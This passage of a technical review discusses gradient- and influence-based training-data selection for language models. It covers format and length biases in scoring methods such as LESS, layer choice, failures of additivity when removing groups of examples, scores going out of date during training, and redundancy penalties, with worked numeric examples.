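The pattern was the same for all three seeds, but the largest factor is for the rarest format. Even for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only about 3% of the selected examples had a letter as their answer. The share of long answers changed much more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the MMLU selection. If LESS had only avoided long answers to this extent and chosen at random among the rest, letters would still have been over-represented 2.7 times. Much of the factor of 3.7 could therefore come from a general preference for shorter answers.

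The BBH figure depends on which examples are counted as step-by-step reasoning. One of the pool's four sources consists of such reasoning, but the rules recognised only 6% of it. When Kim and colleagues counted the whole source, the over-representation fell from 2.4 to 1.7 times.

### Five wordings of one target set

Changes much smaller than a new answer format can also affect the selection. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the target set for each of five tests and selected the top 5% of the pool separately for each version. One version of the GSM8K problems begins with "Solve the following math problem" and labels the solution "Answer", while another begins with "Solve the math problem below" and labels it "Solution".

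Overlap is the number of examples that two selections share, divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random selections would overlap by under 3%. The table gives the average overlap in per cent for LESS and for the paper's own method, CIGA.

| Target test | Llama 2 7B, LESS | Llama 2 7B, CIGA | Qwen3 4B, LESS | Qwen3 4B, CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4 | 42.4 | 62.8 | 50.0 |
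| MMLU | 62.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 68.1 |
| BBH | 68.9 | 71.9 | 48.6 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K | 46.1 | 52.0 | 13.3 | 21.6 |
| HellaSwag | 22.6 | 49.3 | 18.5 | 36.6 |
| Average | 48.2 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 48.7 |

An overlap of 48% means two selections share about 65% of their examples. In the worst case, an overlap of 13%, they share only about 23%, so about three quarters of the selected data depended on the wording of the instruction.

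Some of the rewordings change more than the wording. One version of BBH, for example, removes information by replacing the task description with "Answer the question below". But the overlap was lowest on GSM8K and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the best ending for a passage), where the versions differ only in their instructions and labels.

Low overlap between selections does not necessarily make the selected data worse. LESS and its output-layer version, LESSER, selected mostly different examples, but models trained on either selection performed about equally well. Low overlap does make it hard to defend a claim that a particular example was among the most useful in the pool.

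CIGA aims to make the selection depend less on wording. It starts with a short warm-up run, as LESS does, then computes the training step that each version of each target example would cause in every layer. Each layer l gets the score

S_l = μ_l − 0.7 σ_l

where μ_l is the average size of the step and σ_l is how much the step varies between wordings of the same example, both standardised across layers. CIGA uses only the layer with the highest score, which was always near the middle of the model. It ranks the candidates by gradient cosine in that layer and by text-embedding similarity to the target set, then combines the two rankings. The text ranking gets more weight when rewording changes the gradients a lot compared with the differences between examples.

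The choice of layer accounted for most of the added stability. Without the text ranking, the average overlap was still 56.4% for Llama and 47.0% for Qwen. Gu and colleagues used the same five wordings to choose the layer and to measure stability, so the improvement might be smaller for new wordings. For Qwen on TyDiQA, CIGA was less stable than LESS.

The gains in test scores were modest. Over the five tests, CIGA beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for LESS. CIGA also took 21 hours on one graphics processor, versus 74 for LESS, mainly because it uses one checkpoint instead of four.

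### Why short answers score high

The preference for short answers arises because their gradients tend to be larger. The loss on an answer is usually the average over its tokens, so its gradient is the average of the tokens' gradients, which point in different directions and partly cancel. If an answer has n tokens whose gradients all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 1/√n, which is 1 for a one-token answer and 0.1 for a 100-token answer.

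Suppose the target gradient also has length 1 and points in the same direction as the gradient of one token in each answer. The dot product is then 1 for the short answer and 0.01 for the long one. Dividing by the gradient lengths gives cosines of 1 and 0.1, so the cosine reduces the gap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. The remaining gap is due to direction, because the short answer's gradient comes entirely from the relevant token, while the long answer's also reflects 99 others.

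Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, used LESS with cosine similarity to select data for seven tests at once, with the same number of target examples for each. The pool consisted of reasoning problems, mostly mathematics, code and logic, yet the scores were highest on average for MMLU, which tests general knowledge and has the shortest answers. Average scores tended to fall as answer length increased, with a correlation of −0.77 after excluding IFEval, an instruction-following test that did not fit the pattern.

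Six tests are too few to establish such a correlation, and across individual target examples it was only −0.08. Within each test, shorter answers did not clearly get higher scores, so another difference between the tests, such as answer format, might explain the pattern just as well as length. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens biases the gradient's direction, but they call length only part of the explanation.

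LESS ranks each candidate by its highest score on any test, so MMLU determined more of the selection than any other test. This did not help even on MMLU, where the model scored 64.7 after training on the 10% of the pool that LESS selected, compared with 64.9 after training on a random 10%. On BBH, it scored 62.0 with the LESS selection and 65.0 with the random one.

Their remedy, BIDS, standardises each target example's scores to the same average and spread over the pool. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose score on any one target example most exceeds the current selection's average for that example. With 10% of the data, the average score over the seven tests was 46.0 for BIDS, 44.9 for random selection and 44.4 for LESS. Standardising prevents one test from dominating the selection, but it doesn't change the order of the candidates for any single target example, so candidates that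 rank highest for a mathematics problem because of their format will still rank highest.

### Which layers to compare

The layers chosen for the comparison affect which similarities count. Scores from the word embeddings almost necessarily follow wording. A token's embedding receives a gradient only if the token appears in the text, so only shared tokens contribute to the dot product of two texts' gradients.

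Yeh and colleagues nevertheless recommended scoring with the word embeddings rather than the last layer, because gradients from different examples cancel less in the embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute this. They added errors to eight language datasets, scored the training examples with one group of layers at a time, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, and retrained. They ran this with four models and ten seeds per model. The amount of cancellation in a group of layers had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining.

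Early and middle attention layers usually worked best, and the final classification layer usually worked worst. On Mistral 7B, the best layers beat the worst by 10% to 15%. But the pattern varied between models. For RoBERTa, the smallest model, later attention layers worked best with one score and the word embeddings worked best with another. For Llama 3.2 1B, no combination of layer and score beat removing examples at random.

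The ranking of the layers also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. They normally averaged each training example's scores over all validation examples, so a few very large scores could dominate. They also tried a voting method, in which each correctly classified validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next, and so on. With voting, the final layer's TracIn score on Mistral rose from 12th place among the combinations to a tie for first. The final layer may therefore contain useful information that averaging hides.

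Middle layers were useful both to Vitel and Chhabra, who were looking for wrong labels, and to Gu and colleagues, who wanted scores that don't depend on wording. That is some reason to try middle layers first. But LESSER did well with only the output layer, so no layer seems to be best for every purpose.

### Sentences that teach a rule or a fact

We can tell whether a score has found the right examples only if we know which examples taught the model something. To establish this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models from scratch with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction or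 fact.

For each test item, the score for the wrong sentence was subtracted from the score for the right one, for example "The boy hurt himself" minus "The boy hurt herself". With the best scoring method, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training examples contained the tested construction for sentences like "There are few cars". The share was at most 51% for question word order and for words like "anymore", which need a negation, 30% for reflexives like "himself", and 35% for facts.

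Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both.

Whether these count as errors depends on what taught the model. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the evidence for a fact, they took out sentences that named both things and many that named only one, so the sentences naming only one may have helped teach the fact. The evidence is more direct for grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to find sentences that support a construction without containing it. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy on the construction more than removing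 the same number of random sentences. A sentence that looks like a ranking mistake may therefore have affected what the model learned.

Other results look more like side effects of the method. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length. In so short a text, one name makes up a large part of the gradient, like the single token in the calculation above. So although the scaling stops short texts from ranking high because of gradient length, it can let them rank high because of gradient direction.

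Plain gradient similarity did worse than the two methods that add a curvature correction. One plausible reason is that the correction shrinks directions that many training examples share, including those produced by common wording and formats. Simple word matching also did well. It found the reflexives perfectly, because the right and wrong sentences differ only in that word, but did worse than the best gradient method on facts. Each result comes from a single seed and from models far smaller than current ones.

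### When following the format is right

These scores estimate a change in loss, and format can make up much of the loss. Suppose the right answer to a question is "B". The model gives a probability of 0.2 to answering with an option letter at all and, if it does, a probability of 0.4 to picking B. The probability of the right answer is then 0.08, and the loss splits into two parts:

−log 0.08 = −log 0.2 − log 0.4 = 1.61 + 0.92 = 2.53

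Learning to answer with a letter could remove up to 1.61 of this loss, while knowing the right answer could remove only 0.92. An example that teaches the model to answer with a letter is therefore more helpful, even if it's about a different subject, and a score that ranks it first is correct. This can't fully explain Kim and colleagues' results, because they found the same pattern in chat models, which should already know how to answer with a letter. Perhaps models also use the same internal process to choose an option in all multiple-choice questions.

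Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores, but they reject the claim that the selected examples share the target's reasoning. If a developer's product must return JSON, scores computed against its target set should favor JSON examples. High scores for lists were also partly right in He and colleagues' search for data that weakens refusals, because the list format itself caused some of the weakening.

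Scores that follow answer format are a problem when the developer does not care about the format, or when the model could learn it from almost any data. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model to answer with a letter, so if the selection contains thousands, most of them add no further benefit and displace examples that teach the subject. The first-order estimate doesn't account for this because it scores every example as if it were the next one the model will train on. A gain from format also disappears if the test makes the format clear, as solved examples in the prompt did for MMLU-Pro.

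A selection that depends on the phrase "Solve the following math problem" is a mistake if users will phrase their requests in many ways, even if it gives the lowest loss for that phrase. One precaution is to write the target set in several wordings and formats and average the gradients, which takes little extra work because target sets are small.

A more direct remedy is to subtract the score for a contrasting answer, as He and colleagues did with safe answers and Sindlinger and colleagues with wrong sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues needed the subtraction for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but for the other properties the right sentence alone gave similar rankings. Subtraction works only if the two answers match in form. If the unsafe answer is a list and the safe one is a one-sentence refusal, the effect of the list remains in the score.

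Kim and colleagues recommend testing selection methods against baselines that control for format. One could train a model on the selected data and another on a random subset with the same mix of answer formats and lengths. If the two models do equally well, a simple format filter, which requires no gradients, would have been enough.

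## From scores for single examples to the removal of a whole set

A filter may delete thousands of examples at once, but its scores rate each example as if all the others were staying. Getting from the scores to a set requires additivity, the assumption that the effect of removing a set S is the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time:

effect of removing S = Σ effect of removing z, summed over every z in S

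A group's gradient is the sum of its members' gradients, so the group's score, its dot product with a target gradient, is the sum of its members' scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the influence function's estimates for a test loss add up in the same way. The actual effects of examples on training need not add up, because each example's effect depends on what else is in the data.

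### Duplicates and interactions

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = βx, to the point (1, 0) and two copies of the point (10, 10). The least-squares slope is 200/201, or 0.995. Deleting either copy lowers the slope to 0.990, but deleting both lowers it to 0, which is about 200 times the effect of deleting one. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.0025 for each copy and, because its predictions add, 0.005 for the pair.

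An exact formula from Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, shows where the sum goes wrong. For a regression with one slope, removing the set S lowers the slope by

Σ x r (over the removed points) / Σ x² (over the remaining points)

where r is the label minus the prediction of the model trained on all the data. The top of the fraction is additive, and each copy contributes about 0.5 to it. The bottom is the curvature that the remaining points supply, and it drops from 201 to 101 without one copy and to 1 without both. The influence function always divides by 201.

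Two examples can also matter only together. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and uses half the squared error as its loss. Example D has the input (1, 0) and the label 1, so fitting it requires w₁ = 1. Example E has the input (1, −1) and the label 0, so fitting it requires w₁ = w₂. The test input is (0, 1), with the label 1.

| Trained on | Final weights | Test prediction |
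|---|---|---|
| D and E | (1, 1) | 1 |
| D only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| E only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing either example lowers the prediction by 1, so additivity implies that removing both would lower it by 2, but it falls by only 1. Scoring before training gives a different error. At the starting weights, the gradients of D and E both have a dot product of zero with the test gradient, so both examples appear useless.

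Interactions can also do harm. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that harmful data with little effect on its own can have a larger effect when clean, contrasting data is added. This limits what a developer can learn from checking a dataset in isolation.

### Predicted and actual effects of groups

How badly additivity fails on real data depends on the group removed. Koh, Ang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups of similar examples, such as those with similar inputs or gradients, and groups whose examples all had a high influence on one test point.

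The summed influence scores still ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. But the predicted effects were often far from the actual size, and usually too small. They were not reliably too small for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Those are the groups a data cleaner wants to remove, so the predicted benefit of cleaning cannot be treated as a safe minimum. Koh and colleagues expect the sum to overstate the effect of adding a group.

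They also constructed artificial datasets in which the predicted effect of a group had the wrong sign, so the good ranking they found does not hold for all data. Their analysis of duplicates suggests one reason the ranking was good. The estimate is far too small only when few of the remaining examples affect the model in the same direction as the removed ones, and large datasets usually contain many such examples. They did not determine whether the result holds for neural networks.

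Removing a group also changes the composition of the data. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset in which automatic rules had labelled texts by whether a chemical causes a disease, and they treated the examples labelled by each rule as a group. A rule's influence increased with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This was partly because each rule gave only one of the two labels, so deleting its examples changed the class balance.

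### Searching for the most influential set

Good correlations over many groups do not guarantee that the top-scoring examples form the most influential set. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that choosing the top-scoring examples can miss that set in linear regression, even when the effect of deleting each example on its own is known exactly. They describe two causes, amplification and cancellation.

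Amplification is what happened with the two copies of (10, 10). For c copies of an example, the effect of removing all of them, divided by the effect of removing one, is

c (1 − h) / (1 − c h)

Here h is the example's leverage, the amount by which the model's prediction for it rises when its label rises by 1. With a leverage of 0.01, removing two copies has 2.02 times the effect of removing one, which is almost additive. Removing fifty copies has 99 times the effect, about double what additivity predicts. A large dataset therefore makes additivity a safer assumption for isolated examples, but not for big clusters of similar ones.

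Cancellation occurs when removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. Hu and colleagues give a case in which removing the two points with the largest individual effects has a smaller effect than removing only one of them.

A natural remedy is to remove the top example, retrain, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. This found more influential sets than a single ranking in all three of their experiments, which used linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST. But it can't undo a bad first choice. Konrad and Kuschnig show a plot of five points in which point A has the largest individual effect, so the procedure removes it first. The three points with the largest combined effect are the three leftmost ones, which do not include A. Each has a smaller effect than A, but removing all three makes the fitted line flat.

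For a single regression slope, Konrad and Kuschnig can find exactly which k points change the slope most when removed together. They score each point as x r + η x², where η is the current estimate of the largest possible effect. The first term is the point's direct contribution, and the second accounts for the curvature lost when the point is removed. They take the k highest scores, recompute η from that set, and repeat until the set stops changing. Trying every set of 10 among 100 points would instead take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Their method relies on a formula for a single slope that does not carry over to neural networks.

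Filtering data is easier than searching for the most influential set. A filter only has to find a set whose removal helps more than removing the same number of random examples.

### Single deletions and ranked groups in language models

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, tested both kinds of removal on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF is the curvature-corrected score from which SimpleLoRIF was derived. In the first test, they took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, chose 50 at random, and retrained without each one in turn. They repeated this with 50 seeds because variation between seeds can easily hide the effect of one deletion. Including one full-data run per seed, the test took 2,550 runs. For each of 487 test passages, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores of the 50 deleted passages and the measured effects of deleting them. The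 correlation averaged 0.40.

In the second test, they removed groups of examples from the full set of 232,585 passages. For each of ten test passages, they deleted either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples and retrained with three seeds. The table gives the average change in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) compared with training on the full set.

| Passages removed | Highest-scoring removed | Lowest-scoring removed |
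|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

A score that ranks single deletions only moderately well can still pick out large groups whose removal has a clear effect in the expected direction. Errors in individual scores partly average out over thousands of examples, while the total effect grows well beyond the noise.

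There was no random baseline, and the models trained on less data also took fewer training steps. The shorter training may explain some of the damage from removing the highest-scoring passages, but it probably doesn't explain the improvement from removing the lowest-scoring ones, since training for fewer steps normally makes a model worse. Each removal was also tailored to one test passage, so the results don't show how it affected performance on other text.

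The table also does not show whether the effects added up. The average rise per removed passage was about 30 times smaller for the largest group than for the smallest, but the largest group also includes many lower-scoring passages, so its average could be smaller even if the effects did add up. Testing this would require comparing each group's change with the sum of its passages' scores, and Li and colleagues do not report those sums.

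They do report such a comparison for random halves of the data. This standard test, the linear datamodeling score, involves training models on many random subsets and correlating their losses with the summed scores. The curvature-corrected LoRIF score reached 0.34, and the plain gradient dot product reached 0.06. Hu and colleagues object that the test assumes additivity, so it may favour methods that share the assumption over methods that describe the training data better. Still, the result is a reason not to add up plain dot products to forecast how much a removal will help. It does not rule out using them to rank examples, as SafeTulu did with some success.

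*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* includes the random baseline missing here. For each of 15 grammatical constructions, the experiment removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5% of the training text. This lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences chosen for a different construction had a median effect of only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences were not just useful in general.

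For the five constructions that occurred often enough to test, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction did less damage than removing the 60,000 influential sentences without it. One likely reason is that many other sentences with the construction remained in the data and could substitute for the removed ones, as the second copy of (10, 10) did.

### How scores go out of date

Examples D and E also illustrate a second problem, which is that an example's score depends on the model's current weights. Before training, E's gradient has a dot product of 0 with the test gradient. After one step on D with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are (0.1, 0) and the dot product is 0.1, so E has become helpful only because the weights changed. Scores therefore apply to the model used to compute them, and training on a newly selected subset produces a different model.

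*ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which one-step scores soon lost their predictive power as training continued. This fits the finding that LESS and LESSER achieved most of their reduction in target loss within the first ten training steps. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B for four passes on 5% of a data pool. Selecting the data again before every pass gave an average score of 38.0 over four tests, compared with 36.3 for a single LESS selection and 32.5 for random data.

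Most of the 1.7-point gain over LESS came from TyDiQA, where the score rose from 53.2 to 57.6. Selecting again also exposes the model to more distinct examples than four passes over the same subset. The comparison did not include a fresh random subset for each pass, which would have shown how much of the gain this explains.

Calculating gradients for the whole pool before every pass takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues reduced it by clustering the examples by gradient and sampling mostly from clusters that had produced high scores. After the first selection, they scored 20% of the pool each time, and the average fell only from 38.0 to 37.6.

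Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, measured how quickly the scores change. They saved the gradients of 10,000 candidates after 80 steps of a warm-up run, and 40 steps later compared them with fresh gradients for the target set, which take little time to compute because the set is small. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with a fully recomputed ranking, but missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the recomputed top tenth. For one model, the share missed rose from 14% after 40 steps to 31% after 240. Gradients saved earlier, at step 40, went out of date faster.

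An example near the bottom of the old ranking is unlikely to have reached the top, so Su and colleagues recompute gradients only for the top 30%. For example, if selection requires a score of 0.50 and no score has changed by more than 0.05, a candidate with an old score below 0.45 cannot qualify, so its gradient need not be recomputed. In all seven settings, this partial update recovered the same top tenth as a full update, while recomputing a random 30% recovered 89% to 92% of it. On one graphics processor, computing gradients took 18 minutes instead of 66.

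The method saves computation only from the second selection onward, because the first needs gradients for every candidate. If the new scores of the recomputed examples differ greatly from their old ones, the remaining old scores are probably unreliable too, and checking this needs no extra gradients.

### Penalising redundancy

Up-to-date scores are of little use with a poor selection rule. Half of the candidates in this experiment were GSM8K mathematics problems and half were general instructions from Dolly. With GSM8K as the target, Su and colleagues selected 1,000 examples in several ways, trained Qwen3 4B on them, and measured its accuracy on new GSM8K problems:

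| Selection rule | Share of gradients recomputed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100% | 26.3 |
| Random | none | 38.9 |
| Highest scores, with quotas | 100% | 55.3 |
| Highest scores, with quotas | 30% | 51.0 |

Without quotas, the method chose 1,000 GSM8K problems, nearly all of them short, and did much worse than random selection. Each problem scored well individually, but the set was too uniform. Quotas that required equal numbers from the two sources and from four ranges of prompt length raised accuracy by 29 points. Skipping 70% of the gradient computation lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, roughly the standard deviation between training runs on identical data. Some of these large differences may reflect the form of the answers more than mathematical ability, because the test required an exact match within 256 tokens.

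Quotas require knowing which categories matter. A more general approach is to lower an example's score if it resembles those already selected. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, choose the set S that maximises

f(S) = Σ Rel(z) − λ Σ w(z, z′)

Rel(z) is the example's total similarity to the target set. The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different examples in S, so it counts each pair twice. With a single checkpoint of weight 1, w(z, z′) is 1 plus the cosine of the two gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The function is submodular, which means that the gain from adding an example never increases as the set grows. The method builds the set greedily, adding at each step the example with the largest gain:

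gain(z) = Rel(z) − 2λ Σ w(z, z′), summed over the examples z′ already selected

Say we want two of three problems. Two are almost identical algebra problems with relevances of 1.0 and 0.9 and a gradient cosine of 0.95. The third is a geometry problem with a relevance of 0.6 and a cosine of 0 with both. Ranking by relevance picks the two algebra problems. With λ = 0.2, the greedy method also starts with the first algebra problem, but then the gains are

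- second algebra problem: 0.9 − 0.4 × 1.95 = 0.12
- geometry problem: 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20

so it picks geometry. With λ = 0.1 the gains are 0.51 and 0.40, and it would pick the second algebra problem after all.

The benefit was largest for small subsets. On MMLU with Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues improved on LESS by 0.9 points when selecting 5% of the pool and by 2.7 points when selecting 0.5%. At 0.5%, LESS was hardly better than random selection. For the 2.7-point result, they also added a few synthetic examples to the selection. In a separate breakdown, the redundancy penalty alone raised the score from 45.9 to 47.4.

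Another way to get variety is to spread the picks across the target examples, as Nayak and colleagues' round-robin rule does, but it can still pick two near-copies as matches for different targets. Zhao and colleagues tried an objective that rewards having one close match for each target example, and it did worse than taking the highest scores. After about ten picks, every target example had a close match, and the remaining picks were almost random.

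None of these rules would find D and E. A redundancy penalty can only lower an example's value as the set grows, but E gains value once D is in the set.

### Choosing how much to remove

Scores for single examples cannot determine the best amount to remove, because that depends on the effect of removing the examples together. Removing several fractions of the data and retraining each time accounts for duplicates and interactions, and takes far less computation than testing examples individually. In Reddy and colleagues' safety experiments, removing 20% worked better than removing 40%. In the LoRIF experiment, removing low-scoring passages was still helping at 25%, so the best cut-off may lie beyond the range that Li and colleagues tested.

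Each fraction needs a random baseline of the same size and more than one seed. When Su and colleagues retrained on identical selections, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.25 points. With three runs per fraction, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 5-point advantage for one cut-off could easily be chance. The best of several cut-offs will also tend to look better than it is, so it is worth repeating the winning run with new seeds and evaluating it on test data not used to choose it.

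Removing the data in rounds, with new scores after each retraining, addresses both outdated scores and some of the interactions. It is a coarser version of the procedure that Hu and colleagues found to work better than a single ranking, though they tested it only on small models. A few extra runs may be worthwhile when the goal is to remove harmful data, but when the goal is to save computation, they can easily use as much as the pruning saves.
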